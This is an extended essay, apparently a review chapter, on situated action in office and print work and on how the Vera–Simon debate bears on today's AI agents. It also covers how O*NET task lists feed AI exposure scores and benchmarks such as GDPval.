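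The print operators sorted their in-trays by delivery date but seldom worked through them in that order. An operator might start a run of several thousand plain copies and scan the next few jobs while it printed. If a regular monthly report was due, they might print its covers before the text arrived. Operators could hear from a change in a machine's pitch that it was about to run out of paper, and whoever was nearest could refill it. At one northern site, they could see through a window whether Mary, who served customers at the counter, had time to spare, and could pass her a job with a look and a nod.

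PF2 couldn't record much of this work. Operators had to press keys at a terminal when they started and finished each process, and they needed a job number to record anything, so they couldn't log work they had begun before the order came. The software also allowed only one operator per process, and one process per operator at a time. An operator who scanned one job while another job printed could record only the scanning. If three people shared a job, they had to choose one to be recorded as having done it, and the other two might look idle.

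PF2 didn't control the printing machines, so it didn't physically stop people from working as before. They had difficulty because they had to account for their work in a form that didn't fit it.

The London site kept trying to record work as it happened. Staff found they could log a second, overlapping job afterwards as a "labour charge". They could also group small jobs together, but PF2 then divided the materials equally among them, so a job printed entirely on white paper might appear to have used 0.09 sheets of blue. The staff worked overtime every week from the start of the contract. In six months they cleared their in-trays during the working day only once, after PF2 had been down for three days.

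The northern sites stopped using the terminals. Printers made notes on the paper docket that travelled with each job, and an administrative worker typed them all in at the end of the day or the next morning. The department still got an account of what it was paying for, but the company gave up the live view of the shopfloor that PF2 was meant to provide. Completing the record afterwards, as K and R had done because a page was missing, was the daily routine at these sites.

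Some of the delay in London came from the time operators spent pressing keys, so it can't all be attributed to working to rule. A complicated job could take several minutes to register, and an operator might handle tens of jobs a day. Bowers and colleagues give no output figures from before PF2 arrived, so it is impossible to tell how much of the overtime PF2 caused.

They also partly defend the software. The department had good reason to want a record of what the printers did, and a nod through a window doesn't leave one. They argue that a system like PF2 may be reasonable if, among other things, the company allows for the extra work when it bids for the contract.

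### How often exceptions occur

A manager could accept all of this and still point out that most invoices match, and these studies can't show otherwise. Suchman calls her study "suggestive rather than exhaustive". Her single case began with a past-due notice, which is a sign of trouble, and she doesn't report how many other invoices went through smoothly.

Orr says that most copier failures are boring. Routine maintenance was also a major part of the job, but technicians didn't tell stories about it, so a researcher who listens to their stories will hear mostly about unusual repairs. Brown and Duguid (1991), in *Organizational Learning and Communities-of-Practice*, write that there is "usually" a fundamental difference between how people work and how organisations describe that work. That may be right, but nobody in these three studies counted how often the two differ.

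Counting the exceptions would still not show how much of the clerk's time they take, because exceptions take longer than ordinary cases. Suppose that 90 invoices out of 100 match and take two minutes each, while the other ten, like the one for the gloves, take twenty minutes each. Those ten would take 200 of the clerk's 380 minutes, more than half. If only one invoice in 100 didn't match, it would take about 9% of the time. Suchman gives no times for her office, so either could be true there.

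There is some evidence about where the gaps in the copier manual were. Orr found that most of the faults the manual covered correctly had become routine for experienced technicians, while most of the serious faults then occurring weren't in it. Technicians had a similar complaint in 1991, when Xerox researchers showed them an AI program for diagnosing faults. According to Brand, they called the program ingenious but not much use, because it covered only common faults that everyone already knew how to fix. Beginners might have found it more helpful.

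The researchers then built a database of technicians' own tips and tried an early version in France, comparing 40 technicians who had it with 40 similar technicians who didn't. After two months, the group with the database had about 10% lower parts costs and about 10% shorter service times. These savings roughly indicate what some of the missing knowledge was worth. The database also shows that people could write some of that knowledge down once someone asked the technicians for it.

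Jobs in the print shop are hard to sort into smooth cases and exceptions. Operators rearranged in-trays and passed jobs to Mary when nothing had gone wrong, so a count of exceptions would have left those jobs out. They made such adjustments all day, and nobody measured how much of their time this took.

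## Whether situated action can be modelled

K and R were solving a problem when they used a sales tax figure to work out what was on a lost page. Computer scientists had been writing programs to solve problems since the 1950s, and some thought a program might be capable of situated action too. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, and Alonso Vera argued for this view in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993. Suchman and the computer scientist William Clancey replied in the same issue.

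The dispute went beyond office work. Duguid (2013) explains in *On rereading* that the strongest form of AI rested on the idea that people might be Turing machines, an abstract kind of computer. If so, a computer could in principle do anything a person can. When a computer fell short, it might need more computing power, or the idea itself might be wrong.

### Vera and Simon's case

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, collected claims from several supporters of the situated view because, they admit, nobody had written an official statement of it. In their summary, supporters hold that situated action requires no internal representations, plans or symbols, that people perceive directly what things are for, and that a person's surroundings are defined socially. Vera and Simon attribute to Suchman the "rather extreme" position that plans matter before and after an action but hardly at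 all during it.

Vera and Simon's evidence was Suchman's example of a canoeist who plans a route through rapids. Suchman had written that once in the water, "you effectively abandon the plan" and fall back on skill. Vera and Simon reply that anyone likely to have to abandon the plan would be foolish to set off. They say an expert's plan has a rough route and some ways of getting back to it, so the canoeist dodges a rock and then heads for the route again. They call a plan a *strategy* if each step depends on current information, and they think most human plans are strategies.

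They then define a *physical symbol system*. Its memory holds patterns, called symbols. Its processes turn sensory input into symbols, change stored symbols, and turn some of them into movement. The system can tell whether two symbols match, and act differently depending on whether they do. Each symbol also refers to something, and the system can use the symbol to reach that thing or stored information about it. Symbols don't have to be words, and people needn't be aware of them. On this account, a driver who rounds a bend without thinking about the steering wheel is still using a rule: if the road curves left, turn left.

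The paper's neatest example is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of discs of different sizes. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one. One program solves it by dividing the stack into smaller and smaller stacks and keeping a list of the ones it still has to move. It never checks the pegs, so it fails if somebody else moves a disc.

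A second program keeps no list. It finds the largest disc that isn't on the target peg yet and tries to move it there. If other discs are in the way, it takes the largest of those and tries to move it to the remaining peg, and so on until it reaches a disc it can move. With three discs, it tries the large one, then the middle one, and finally moves the small one. After each move, it checks the pegs and starts over, so if someone rearranged the discs halfway through, it would carry on from the new arrangement. A program made of symbols and rules can therefore respond to the current situation. People new to the puzzle often use a method like this, and tend to switch to planning whole stacks as they improve.

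Other examples operated in more demanding conditions. Phoenix fought forest fires in a simulation of Yellowstone National Park. Its bulldozers had reflexes that worked in seconds, while its planning could take hours. If the wind changed, a bulldozer could move away from the fire without waiting for orders, and the planner would revise the plan once a routine check showed where the bulldozer had gone. Navlab, a robot vehicle, drove itself along a half-mile suburban route with three intersections. One version steered with a neural network that had learned from a human driver. The network could follow a road but couldn't choose which way to turn to reach a destination, so a separate program chose the turns using a map.

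Vera and Simon also argue that their opponents' programs are symbol systems. Rodney Brooks had built robots that wandered around offices without a central model of the world, and Philip Agre and David Chapman had written Pengi, which played a video game without making plans. Pengi kept track of things such as "the bee that is chasing me", which could be a different bee from one moment to the next. Vera and Simon say this is an ordinary symbol, like the word "she". They conclude that psychologists don't need a separate theory of situated action, and that the term is best kept for symbol systems designed to act in real time in complex surroundings.

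Their argument depends heavily on their definition of a symbol. They allow that the firing of a neuron can be one, which makes it hard to think of any purposeful behaviour that would count against them.

### Replies from Clancey and Suchman

Clancey (1993) makes the same complaint in *Situated Action*. He argues that if vending machines, cats and people are all symbol systems, the term can't help us understand how they differ.

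Clancey's main charge is that Vera and Simon confuse two kinds of representation. The first kind includes the plans people write, the maps they draw and the things they say to themselves, all of which they can later reinterpret. The second kind is a scientist's symbolic description of what happens inside a brain, which doesn't imply that the brain contains anything like a written plan. Clancey compares this to DNA, which a biologist can read as a code even though the animal carrying it doesn't read it.

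He illustrates the difference with MYCIN, a medical program that asked its users questions about a patient. Its programmers could store examples of what a term covered, such as pregnancy for "compromised host". But the user still had to work out what the program's rules meant for a particular patient, such as whether one who had missed a period should count as pregnant.

Clancey also thinks that such programs can't go beyond the categories that programmers give them. AARON, a drawing program, could produce an infinite number of pictures of people and trees, but it could never draw a crocodile. Its creator, Harold Cohen, had to rewrite it to change what it could draw, which he did four times in a decade.

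Clancey accepts that researchers can model situated action, writing that "we can model anything symbolically". He agrees that symbolic models usefully describe patterns of behaviour and can control a robot like Navlab in a stable environment. He wants to know what people can do that the programs can't. He also denies that Suchman dismissed planning. On his reading, she meant that people interpret a plan as they act, as they would any other document, and that the plan doesn't run in the background and control their muscles.

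Suchman replied in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action* (1993), and later drew on that exchange for the opening chapter of her second edition (2007). In her introduction to that edition, she explains that she left the original argument unaltered but added footnotes on wording that had caused trouble she didn't foresee. She still holds that plans and other prescriptions rely on actions they can't fully specify. In *Plans, Scripts, and Other Ordering Devices*, a chapter new to the second edition, she treats planning as a situated activity too. People make plans in particular places for particular purposes, and researchers can study how those plans are then used.

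This is very different from saying that plans don't matter, though Vera and Simon had some excuse for reading Suchman that way, since "abandon" is a strong word. But the two sides were mostly answering different questions. Vera and Simon asked whether a program could act sensibly in changing surroundings, and they had programs that did. Suchman asked how people use plans and make sense of each other, which a puzzle-solving program doesn't show. Clancey was arguing about the brain, and he granted that Suchman might find his version of her ideas uninteresting. *Situated cognition* similarly concludes in its abstract that Vera and Simon rebutted many of the situated claims but overlooked an important reading of them.

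They missed a difference between the copier and the Tower of Hanoi. The copier's help program already followed a strategy in their sense, much as the second Tower of Hanoi program does, but it couldn't detect what the users thought they were doing. The puzzle doesn't pose this problem, because everything that matters in it is visible on the three pegs.

### Plans that somebody has to interpret

Agre and Chapman, who built Pengi at MIT, had learned about ethnomethodology from Suchman. Five years before the exchange, in *What are plans for?* (1988), they had proposed a view between the two positions. They thought plans were useful, but that AI researchers misunderstood how people use them.

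The usual idea was that a plan is like a computer program. A clever planner writes it, and a much simpler program, the executive, carries out the steps and hands control back if it gets stuck. Agre and Chapman give four reasons to doubt this:

- Working out such plans quickly becomes too much for any computer.
- Other people and events change the world while the executive is working.
- A simple executive has to have everything spelled out, and nobody can write a plan that detailed.
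- The executive has to match each name in the plan to a real thing, which is often hard with cars in a car park or luggage at an airport.

The last of these is what went wrong when copier users mistook the feeder for the document cover.

They suggest that using a plan is more like following directions from another person, even if you wrote the plan yourself. Agre gave three people directions from his flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. They included "cross straight over Essex then left up the hill", but Essex Street had no sign near that corner. The directions also left out a fence that walkers had to go around. The missing sign bothered all three people, but they found the station easily. "The hill" was enough because they could see only one hill from where they stood.

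Agre and Chapman also videotaped people playing arcade games in pairs. When one player shouted "Turn left!", the other usually didn't turn straight away. She might have to reach the doorway first, or kill a monster that would otherwise shoot her in the back. Sometimes the only possible turn was to the right, and she took it without comment, assuming that her partner had mixed up the words. The players treated all of these responses as following the instruction.

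In this account people still use plans, which can be short because the person using one can see the surroundings and knows roughly what the plan is for. But Agre and Chapman hadn't built a program that used plans this way, and they admitted that many of the technical questions were still unanswered. Pengi used no plans, though Agre and Chapman thought it might sometimes need one if the game got harder, probably in natural language or something close to it.

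### Checklists and production cards

Kjeld Schmidt, who studied how computers can support cooperative work, thought that Suchman's followers had gone too far in the other direction. In *Of maps and scripts* (1999), he points out that K and R were recovering from a breakdown, so their case is weak evidence of how closely people follow a procedure on an ordinary day.

He argues that some formal descriptions, which he calls *scripts*, guide people much more firmly than a map does. A pilot's checklist gives the actions for each stage of a flight, and the crew must do each one once, in order. Its designers chose the steps in advance so that the crew wouldn't have to choose them in the cockpit.

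Schmidt's main example is a factory he calls Repro Equipment, which used cards to control production. Every container of parts had a card with a part number and a quantity. When workers further down the line had used up the parts, they sent the card back as an order for another batch. Nobody could make a part without a card. Workers normally followed the card without looking for reasons not to, because they couldn't have worked out for themselves how thousands of parts and machines depended on one another.

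The system couldn't handle big swings in demand. If workers used up a part that went into only one rarely ordered model, the card would trigger an order for more, though the factory might not need any for months. So a forklift driver who had heard from the order office about a rush job would sometimes put such a card in his back pocket for a while. Managers were delighted when they found out. The chief executive said that without these workers, "we'd have gone bust a long time ago".

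Schmidt concludes that scripts are norms: people follow them unless they have a good reason not to, and must answer for it when they don't. This is a fair correction to the map comparison, and it applies to a lot of office work. A clerk who approves a matching invoice is probably more like the factory worker with a card than a traveller with a map. But the pocketed card also supports Suchman. The script worked as well as it did partly because someone knew when to ignore it, after a colleague in another office told him about an order.

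### Fixed plans and present AI agents

In the abstract of her thesis, Suchman objects that the planning model replaces actions with plans, and the actual circumstances with a representation of the situation. These two objections apply very differently to today's AI agents.

An agent usually works in a loop. Its AI model reads the request, chooses an action such as searching a mailbox, reads the result and chooses the next action. It may start by writing a to-do list, which it can revise at any point. The table compares this with the programs that Agre and Chapman criticised.

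| | 1980s plan-as-program | Typical AI agent in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the plan | Steps in a formal language | Usually ordinary text |
| What carries it out | A simpler program that can't reinterpret it | Usually the same model that wrote it |
| When it can change | When a step fails or a listed condition arises | After any result |
| What things in the plan refer to | Objects the programmers have named | Whatever the model takes the words to mean |

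The objection to fixed plans largely does not apply to agents like this. A note such as "check the delivery with the warehouse" is close to what Agre and Chapman had in mind, because the model has to interpret it for the case at hand.

Some 1980s programs made a new plan when the old one failed, which Agre and Chapman compared to waiting for your car to hit something before changing direction. They wanted a program that would also notice opportunities, as someone going to the kitchen for a pen would stop on seeing one on a desk outside the door. An agent that reads each result before choosing its next action can notice such opportunities, though it may still keep following a list that no longer makes sense. The objection to the older planning programs applies in full to an agent that a company restricts to a fixed series of steps.

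Clancey's complaint about categories has also lost much of its force, because a language model can write about subjects that no programmer listed for it. He also held that people learn with everything they do. Most agents rely on notes instead, and their underlying model doesn't change as they work. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that an agent can't deal with a problem such as a mismatched invoice.

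The success of these agents doesn't prove Vera and Simon right about the mind either, because nobody built the underlying language models by writing down rules of thought of the kind Simon had spent his career studying. Vera and Simon could presumably still have counted a language model as symbolic, since they believed that even Navlab's neural network was.

### What an agent can see and whom it can ask

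The objection about circumstances depends much less on how an agent plans. Phoenix's "Fireboss" directed the firefighting and was the only part of the system with a map of the whole park. It had no sensors, so the rest of its information came from the bulldozers, crews and aircraft. An agent in an accounts office is in much the same position. It may have every purchase order the company has issued, but it can find out about this morning's delivery only if somebody has logged it or answers a message.

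In the case of the gloves, an agent with only the three documents would not find out about the late delivery or the buyer's phone call, however often it replanned. It would have to ask the warehouse and the buyer, and they would have to reply.

People have this problem too. Vera and Simon describe work by the psychologist Jill Larkin, who recorded 100 errors that people made while brewing coffee. Seventy happened because something important was out of sight, such as whether the pot was already full. A glass pot might have prevented some of these errors, but better planning wouldn't have helped much.

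Suchman wrote in 2007 that people and machines have radically unequal access to what is going on, and she thought her analysis of the copier applied equally to the newest conversational interfaces at the time. An agent today can register much more, since anything a user types or says to it can affect what it does next. But users can report a problem only once they know about it, and the pair who copied only their first page didn't realize they had done so for some time.

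Access to information isn't always enough. When GPT-6 Astra misread the missing answers in Epoch AI's pilot experiment, it already had what it needed to suspect its own setup, so seeing more of the office wouldn't have helped.

A company that wants an agent to do the clerk's job therefore has to decide which records the agent can open and whom it can contact, and then check whether it notices when the records are wrong. The forklift driver knew about the rush job because someone in the order office had mentioned it to him. An agent running the card system would also need someone to tell it, and staff may not think to mention such things to software.

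## How occupations become lists of tasks

An economist studying how AI will affect bookkeeping clerks across the United States can't look at every office, the way a company can look at its own accounts office before putting an agent there. The economist needs one description that covers all the clerks. Most studies take this description from O*NET, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025).

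### How O*NET makes its lists

The current release of O*NET, 31.0, has 18,838 task statements for 923 occupations, an average of about 20 per occupation. Release 30.2 had 18,796 task statements.

O*NET's survey contractor picks workplaces from a register of roughly 18 million in America, choosing those in industries likely to employ the occupations it is studying. Staff phone each workplace to find out who works there, and a random sample of those workers gets a questionnaire. The questionnaire has three versions, on work activities, working conditions and knowledge, and all three include the same questions about tasks. An occupation is ready for publication once O*NET has 15 usable copies of each version, so its task ratings may come from as few as 45 people. When workers are hard to find, O*NET asks experts, who need five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising the job.

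The people in the survey rate a ready-made list of tasks, marking whether each one is relevant to their job, how important it is and how often they do it. Analysts maintain the wording and keep a separate file of new and revised statements to try in later surveys. For release 29.3, O*NET used AI and human experts to find new drone-related tasks for 55 occupations.

According to O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0*, each main yearly release from 2020 to 2025 updated the ratings for between 78 and 100 occupations. At that pace, updating all 923 would take about ten years. The August 2026 release updated 205, which would shorten a full cycle to four or five years.

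O*NET also drops tasks that too few people do. Since release 29.0, a task has stayed on the list only if at least 25% of respondents call it relevant, up from 10%. If one clerk in five regularly chased missing deliveries, that task would now be dropped. The cutoff makes sense for describing a typical clerk, but it removes the kind of work that some offices depend on and others don't have.

### Computing an exposure score

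The best-known exposure scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023). Human raters and GPT-4 judged whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes without making the result worse. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. By this measure, about 19% of American workers were in occupations with more than half of their tasks exposed.

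To score an occupation, the forecaster multiplies each task's AI score by its weight and adds up the results:

E = w₁β₁ + w₂β₂ + … + wₙβₙ

Here β is a task's AI score, w is its weight, and the weights add up to 1. Eloundou and colleagues gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) weights tasks by estimates of how workers divide their time, derived from the survey's questions on relevance and frequency.

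The table works this out for an accounts clerk. All the numbers are invented.

| Listed task | Share of time (w) | AI score (β) | w × β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match orders, receipts and invoices | 40% | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Write to suppliers and buyers | 30% | 1 | 0.30 |
| Prepare monthly reports | 20% | 1 | 0.20 |
| Sort paper mail | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 0.70 |

Suppose somebody watches the clerk for a month and finds that a fifth of the clerk's time goes on reconciling records that disagree, which isn't on the list. The four listed tasks take up the other 80% of the clerk's time, so they contribute 0.8 × 0.70, or 0.56, to the new score. If AI can't help with reconciling, the score falls from 0.70 to 0.56. If AI could halve the time spent reconciling, the score would be 0.66 if it needed extra software to do so and 0.76 if it didn't. Leaving work off the list exaggerates exposure only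 if AI helps less with that work than with the rest of the job.

Many forecasts count the workers in occupations that score above 0.5, and this clerk's score is above 0.5 in all three cases. The score would fall to 0.5 if reconciling took up about 29% of the clerk's time and AI gave no help with it.

The forecaster's choices can make a bigger difference. The 0.5 for tasks that need extra software reflects a decision about how much to credit programs that may not exist yet. This clerk scores 0.50 with no credit and 0.90 with full credit. Mouchel and colleagues varied the credit in the same way for the 2023 scores across the whole country, and the number of workers above the line was 5.5 million with no credit and 74.1 million with full credit.

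Exposure scores also depend on the rater. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Yin and colleagues gave the 2023 instructions to three newer AI models and found that average exposure differed 3.6-fold among them. The weights given to the listed tasks seem to matter little by comparison. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.9995 between occupation scores that weight tasks by importance and scores that don't, although reweighting can't account for work missing from the list.

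The formula assumes that one list suits every workplace, that the list stays accurate, and that AI's effect on one task doesn't depend on its effect on the others. Eloundou and colleagues weren't sure that occupations break down completely into tasks, and wrote that if the breakdown represents most work poorly, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

### Differences between workplaces

O*NET's managers say they designed their estimates to help people tell occupations apart, and that the estimates may miss subtler differences between industries. To check whether the choice of industries matters, they compared results for 18 occupations using industries that covered at least 80% of the workers and industries that covered only half. The averages hardly differed. This is reassuring about the averages, but two groups of clerks can have the same average while the clerks in each group do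 very different jobs.

In *Putting Tasks to the Test*, Autor and Handel (2013) asked individual workers what tasks they did at work. The answers varied a good deal among people in the same occupation, and the differences helped predict who earned more. Careless survey answers wouldn't predict pay, so at least some of this variation was real.

Forecasts of automation can change greatly when researchers look at individual jobs instead of whole occupations. Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations and estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) used a survey in which workers described their own jobs, and estimated 9%. One of their examples was bookkeeping clerks, an occupation to which Frey and Osborne gave a 98% chance of automation. Only 24% of the clerks in the survey did their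 jobs without any group work or face-to-face contact.

Both figures are poor guides to 2026 because they rest on judgments about the technology of the early 2010s, and an AI agent can now handle much of the contact that takes place in writing. The gap between them is still informative, because it came largely from describing each worker's job separately instead of using one description for the whole occupation.

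Mouchel and colleagues tried to include some workplace context in the ratings. They had seven AI models rate every task twice. The second time, the models also received news and research about AI, instructions to break the task into parts, and six facts about the occupation, such as how often people in it talk face to face. Averaged over the seven models, the ratings put 69.0 million workers above the 0.5 line without this material and 39.0 million with it. The test can't show which addition made the difference. The facts about the occupation are averages, so they are the same for a clerk who works only at a screen and one who spends all day on the warehouse floor.

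### Change over time

Jobs also change without changing their names. In *Within-Occupation Changes Dominate Changes in What Workers Do*, Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) used O*NET data from 2005 to 2015 to separate the effect of people moving into different occupations from the effect of changes within the occupations themselves. They found that changes within occupations accounted for most of the change in a country's work. A forecaster who updates the number of workers in each occupation but keeps the old task lists will therefore miss most of the change.

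The AI scores also go out of date, yet researchers were still using the 2023 scores in 2026. When Mouchel and colleagues rated the tasks again, the score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86 in one version of their index, and the score for market research analysts rose from 0.50 to 0.89. The score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. AI almost certainly hasn't become worse at transcription since 2023, so that drop must come mainly from the new method, which used different models, instructions and weights. Scores from different years can't show how much AI has improved unless the method stayed the same.

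### When tasks depend on one another

Adding up separate tasks works best when doing one badly doesn't spoil the others. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, gives the example of a cook, for whom following most of the recipe isn't enough. Economists describe work where one badly done task can spoil the rest with an *O-ring* model, named after the small seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

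When the tasks in a job depend on one another, the ones AI can't do may become more valuable. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, argue that workers freed from the automated tasks can concentrate on the remaining bottlenecks, and their income can rise. If AI matched all the easy invoices, the clerk could spend the day on the mismatches that hold up payments. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that ordinary exposure scores overstate how many workers AI will displace from such jobs.

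But dependence between steps can also lead a company to automate more than the scores suggest. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which AI can carry out several steps in a row while a worker checks only the last result. If the result is wrong, the AI tries again, so the worker's expected time is the time for one check divided by the AI's chance of getting every step right.

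Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the clerk takes 2 minutes to collect the records by hand. Checking an AI's attempt would take 3 minutes, and the AI succeeds 90% of the time, so using it would take 3 ÷ 0.9, or about 3.3 minutes on average. Doing this step by hand is faster. Comparing the records takes 10 minutes by hand, but with AI it takes a 4-minute check at an 80% success rate, or 5 minutes on average. Choosing the faster method for each step separately gives a total of 2 + 5, or 7 minutes.

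If the AI does both steps and the clerk checks only the comparison, the time is 4 ÷ (0.9 × 0.8), or about 5.6 minutes. Giving the AI both steps saves time even though the clerk does one of them faster by hand than with AI. Someone who scored the steps one at a time would have left that step to the clerk. The saving is possible only because the two steps are next to each other, so a job in which the steps suited to AI are clustered should gain more than one in which they are scattered.

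Demirer and colleagues looked for this pattern in real data. O*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had an AI model put each occupation's tasks in a plausible order. They also used 525 groups of business processes whose steps practitioners had written down in order. Their evidence of which steps AI performs came from Anthropic's records of how people use its chatbot, Claude.

In both sets, AI-performed steps sat next to one another more often than they would by chance. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to perform a task when it also performed a neighbouring one, after allowing for differences between types of work. But the average run was only 1.45 tasks in the O*NET data and 1.16 steps in the business processes, so most runs were a single task or step. The records fit the theory, but because they pool many people's conversations,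 they don't show any one worker giving AI two steps in a row.

The same model includes the cost of part of what Strauss called articulation work. When one worker hands work to another, someone has to explain what has been done, why, and what state the work is in. Demirer and colleagues use the example of a professor who wipes the board during a lecture. A cleaner's time is cheaper, but finding and briefing one while the students wait would cost more than it saved. AI could make such hand-offs cheaper by writing the explanation, which would encourage companies to split jobs up. It could also reduce the skill each task needs, which would make it cheaper to keep several tasks in one job. The model doesn't predict which effect will be larger.

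### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014), the economist David Autor used this to explain why some tasks had been hard to computerise. Programmers had to write down the rules of a task, which they could do for bookkeeping calculations but not for things people do without being able to say how, such as recognising a bird from a glimpse or writing a persuasive paragraph.

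Learning from examples weakens this barrier, because nobody has to state the rule. A program can learn to name birds from labelled photographs, even if the people who labelled them couldn't explain how they knew. Autor already discussed machine learning as a way round the problem, and language models now write persuasive paragraphs. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* bases its exposure measure on how feasible it is to train AI on a task by *reinforcement learning*, a different kind of learning in which a system tries things and receives a reward when they work.

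What a system can learn depends on the data it gets. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026), data make AI better at the tasks it already does and extend the range of tasks it can do. Even when the model ends in full automation, the share of tasks left to people shrinks ever more slowly toward the end.

An accounts office may have thousands of paid invoices on file, but K and R's finished file would not have recorded their search. A system trained on such files would learn much more about what a complete record looks like than about how to complete one.

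Polanyi's point, about knowledge that people can't put into words, also differs from Suchman's, though people often confuse the two. The clerk with the missing gloves could easily explain why calling the warehouse was a good idea, but couldn't have written it down the day before, because the invoice hadn't come.

### Counting what people use AI for

Some researchers count what people do with AI instead of asking what it could do. Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic match conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. Mouchel and colleagues explain that a task scores above zero only if it appears at least 100 times in the data and its 2023 exposure score was at least 0.5. Tasks that meet both conditions score between 0.5 and 1, depending on how far people hand them over to Claude instead of working on them with Claude.

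Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a score above zero. The others may be tasks that AI can't do, or tasks for which people use another company's product, such as the specialised services lawyers often have. A task also scores zero if raters decided in 2023 that it had no exposure, however often people now use Claude for it, so the measure is a poor independent check on the ratings it is supposed to improve on.

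Using Claude for a task doesn't always make it much faster. Of 1,288 tasks for which people used Claude, one version of Mouchel and colleagues' index rated 304 as not exposed. Most of these tasks included some drafting or paperwork, but the slow part was something else.

*Working with AI* (2025) uses conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, and its results depend heavily on the cut-off for counting a work activity as covered. Almost no workers have half of their work covered if an activity must make up at least 1% of conversations, but almost all do if the cut-off is 0.01%.

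### Splitting tasks into smaller pieces

Another response is to make the list finer. Many O*NET statements combine several activities, which can make it hard to tell which one AI would help with. In *Where can AI be used?*, Cai, YeckehZaare and colleagues (2026) split these statements into 15,989 "atomic" activities and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. For instance, "Select banding methods to permit identification of chromosome pairs" belongs with "Select method". They assume that if AI can do a general activity, such as writing, it can probably do more specific kinds, such as writing reports, unless there is evidence to the contrary. Some benchmark designers instead use a coarser list of only 18 activities.

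Cai and colleagues then sorted 13,275 AI applications into the tree. About 92% of them fell under 6.8% of the activities. None fell under "Collaborate" or "Confer", which a developer might see as a gap in the market.

Splitting work into smaller pieces solves the problem of compound tasks but makes differences between workplaces harder to see. Eloundou and colleagues noticed that one of O*NET's general activities, "Execute sales or other financial transactions", covers both casino staff who cash cheques and online merchants who email confirmations. The merchant could do all of it on a computer, while the casino cashier has a customer at the window. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) describes a related difficulty. A task statement alone is often too vague for a search to find relevant evidence about AI, so the search also needs the description of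 the job.

### Comparing occupations

Despite their faults, inventories let researchers answer questions that they can't answer with fieldwork. Suchman studied one accounting office, Orr travelled with six technicians, and Bowers and colleagues described three print shops. None of them could tell from this work whether clerks are more exposed to AI than paralegals, or whether exposure rises with pay. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) reports that O*NET has data from workers or experts for 912 occupations. In the 2023 scores, average exposure is 0.177 for the lowest-paid fifth of American workers and 0.498 for the highest-paid fifth. Mouchel and colleagues' newer versions have the same pattern.

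Comparisons like this can remain accurate even when the lists leave out a lot of work. If every list left out a fifth of the job, and AI could do none of that fifth, counting that work would lower every score by 20% and leave the order of occupations unchanged. The order also stays fairly stable when the method changes. The 2023 scores and one of the 2026 indexes have a rank correlation of 0.91 across occupations, although this falls to 0.54 if tasks that need extra software get no credit.

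Exposure scores are also somewhat related to unemployment risk. Lund and colleagues report that Frank and colleagues combined five existing measures and explained 29.8% of the variation in this risk between occupations. No single measure predicted the risk well, and some even gave opposite predictions, so a forecast based on one set of scores could easily be wrong.

The comparison is least reliable for occupations whose task lists leave out unusually large amounts of work. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, the three AI models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix thinking with physical work. Lund and colleagues see this as a sign that task lists describe judgment and relationships poorly. It could also mean that the instructions for raters are unclear for such jobs. Either way, exposure scores are among the hardest to trust for supervisors like R, who spent her time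 helping K work out what the office had already paid for.

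## How work becomes a benchmark task

Benchmark designers often start from task lists too, but they have to turn each task into something an AI system can attempt and somebody can score. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each make up more than 5% of US GDP. These are the mostly digital occupations in each sector whose workers earn the most in total. An occupation counted as mostly digital if an AI model classed at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by the survey ratings, as digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, each with a request and a finished deliverable, such as a report or a spreadsheet. A typical task takes a professional about seven hours.

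### From a grants office to a test item

One of the public GDPval tasks is to design a form for judging which applicants for government grants might mismanage the money. The AI takes the role of a federal grants manager and gets a written request for the form. The request names the federal regulations that apply but doesn't include their text. The task ends when the AI submits the form. In a real office, as Hua and colleagues point out, somebody would have to sign off the form and archive it, and reviewers would then use it on actual applicants.

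Hua and colleagues want designers to record four things about every such task:

| Field | What it records | The grant task |
|---|---|---|
| Represented activity | The kind of work the task stands for | Design |
| Tested setting | The materials, tools and role the AI gets, and where in the workflow it starts | The role of grants manager, a written request, no reference documents |
| Required work product | What the work must leave for the next person or system to use | A risk assessment form for grant reviews |
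| Evaluated result | The part of the work product that the score checks | The form's quality beside a professional's, and a 54-point checklist |

Suchman argued that work changes with the materials and circumstances at hand. A benchmark designer should therefore report what the AI had to work with, including any choices the designer had already made for it, such as which documents matter or what format the answer should take.

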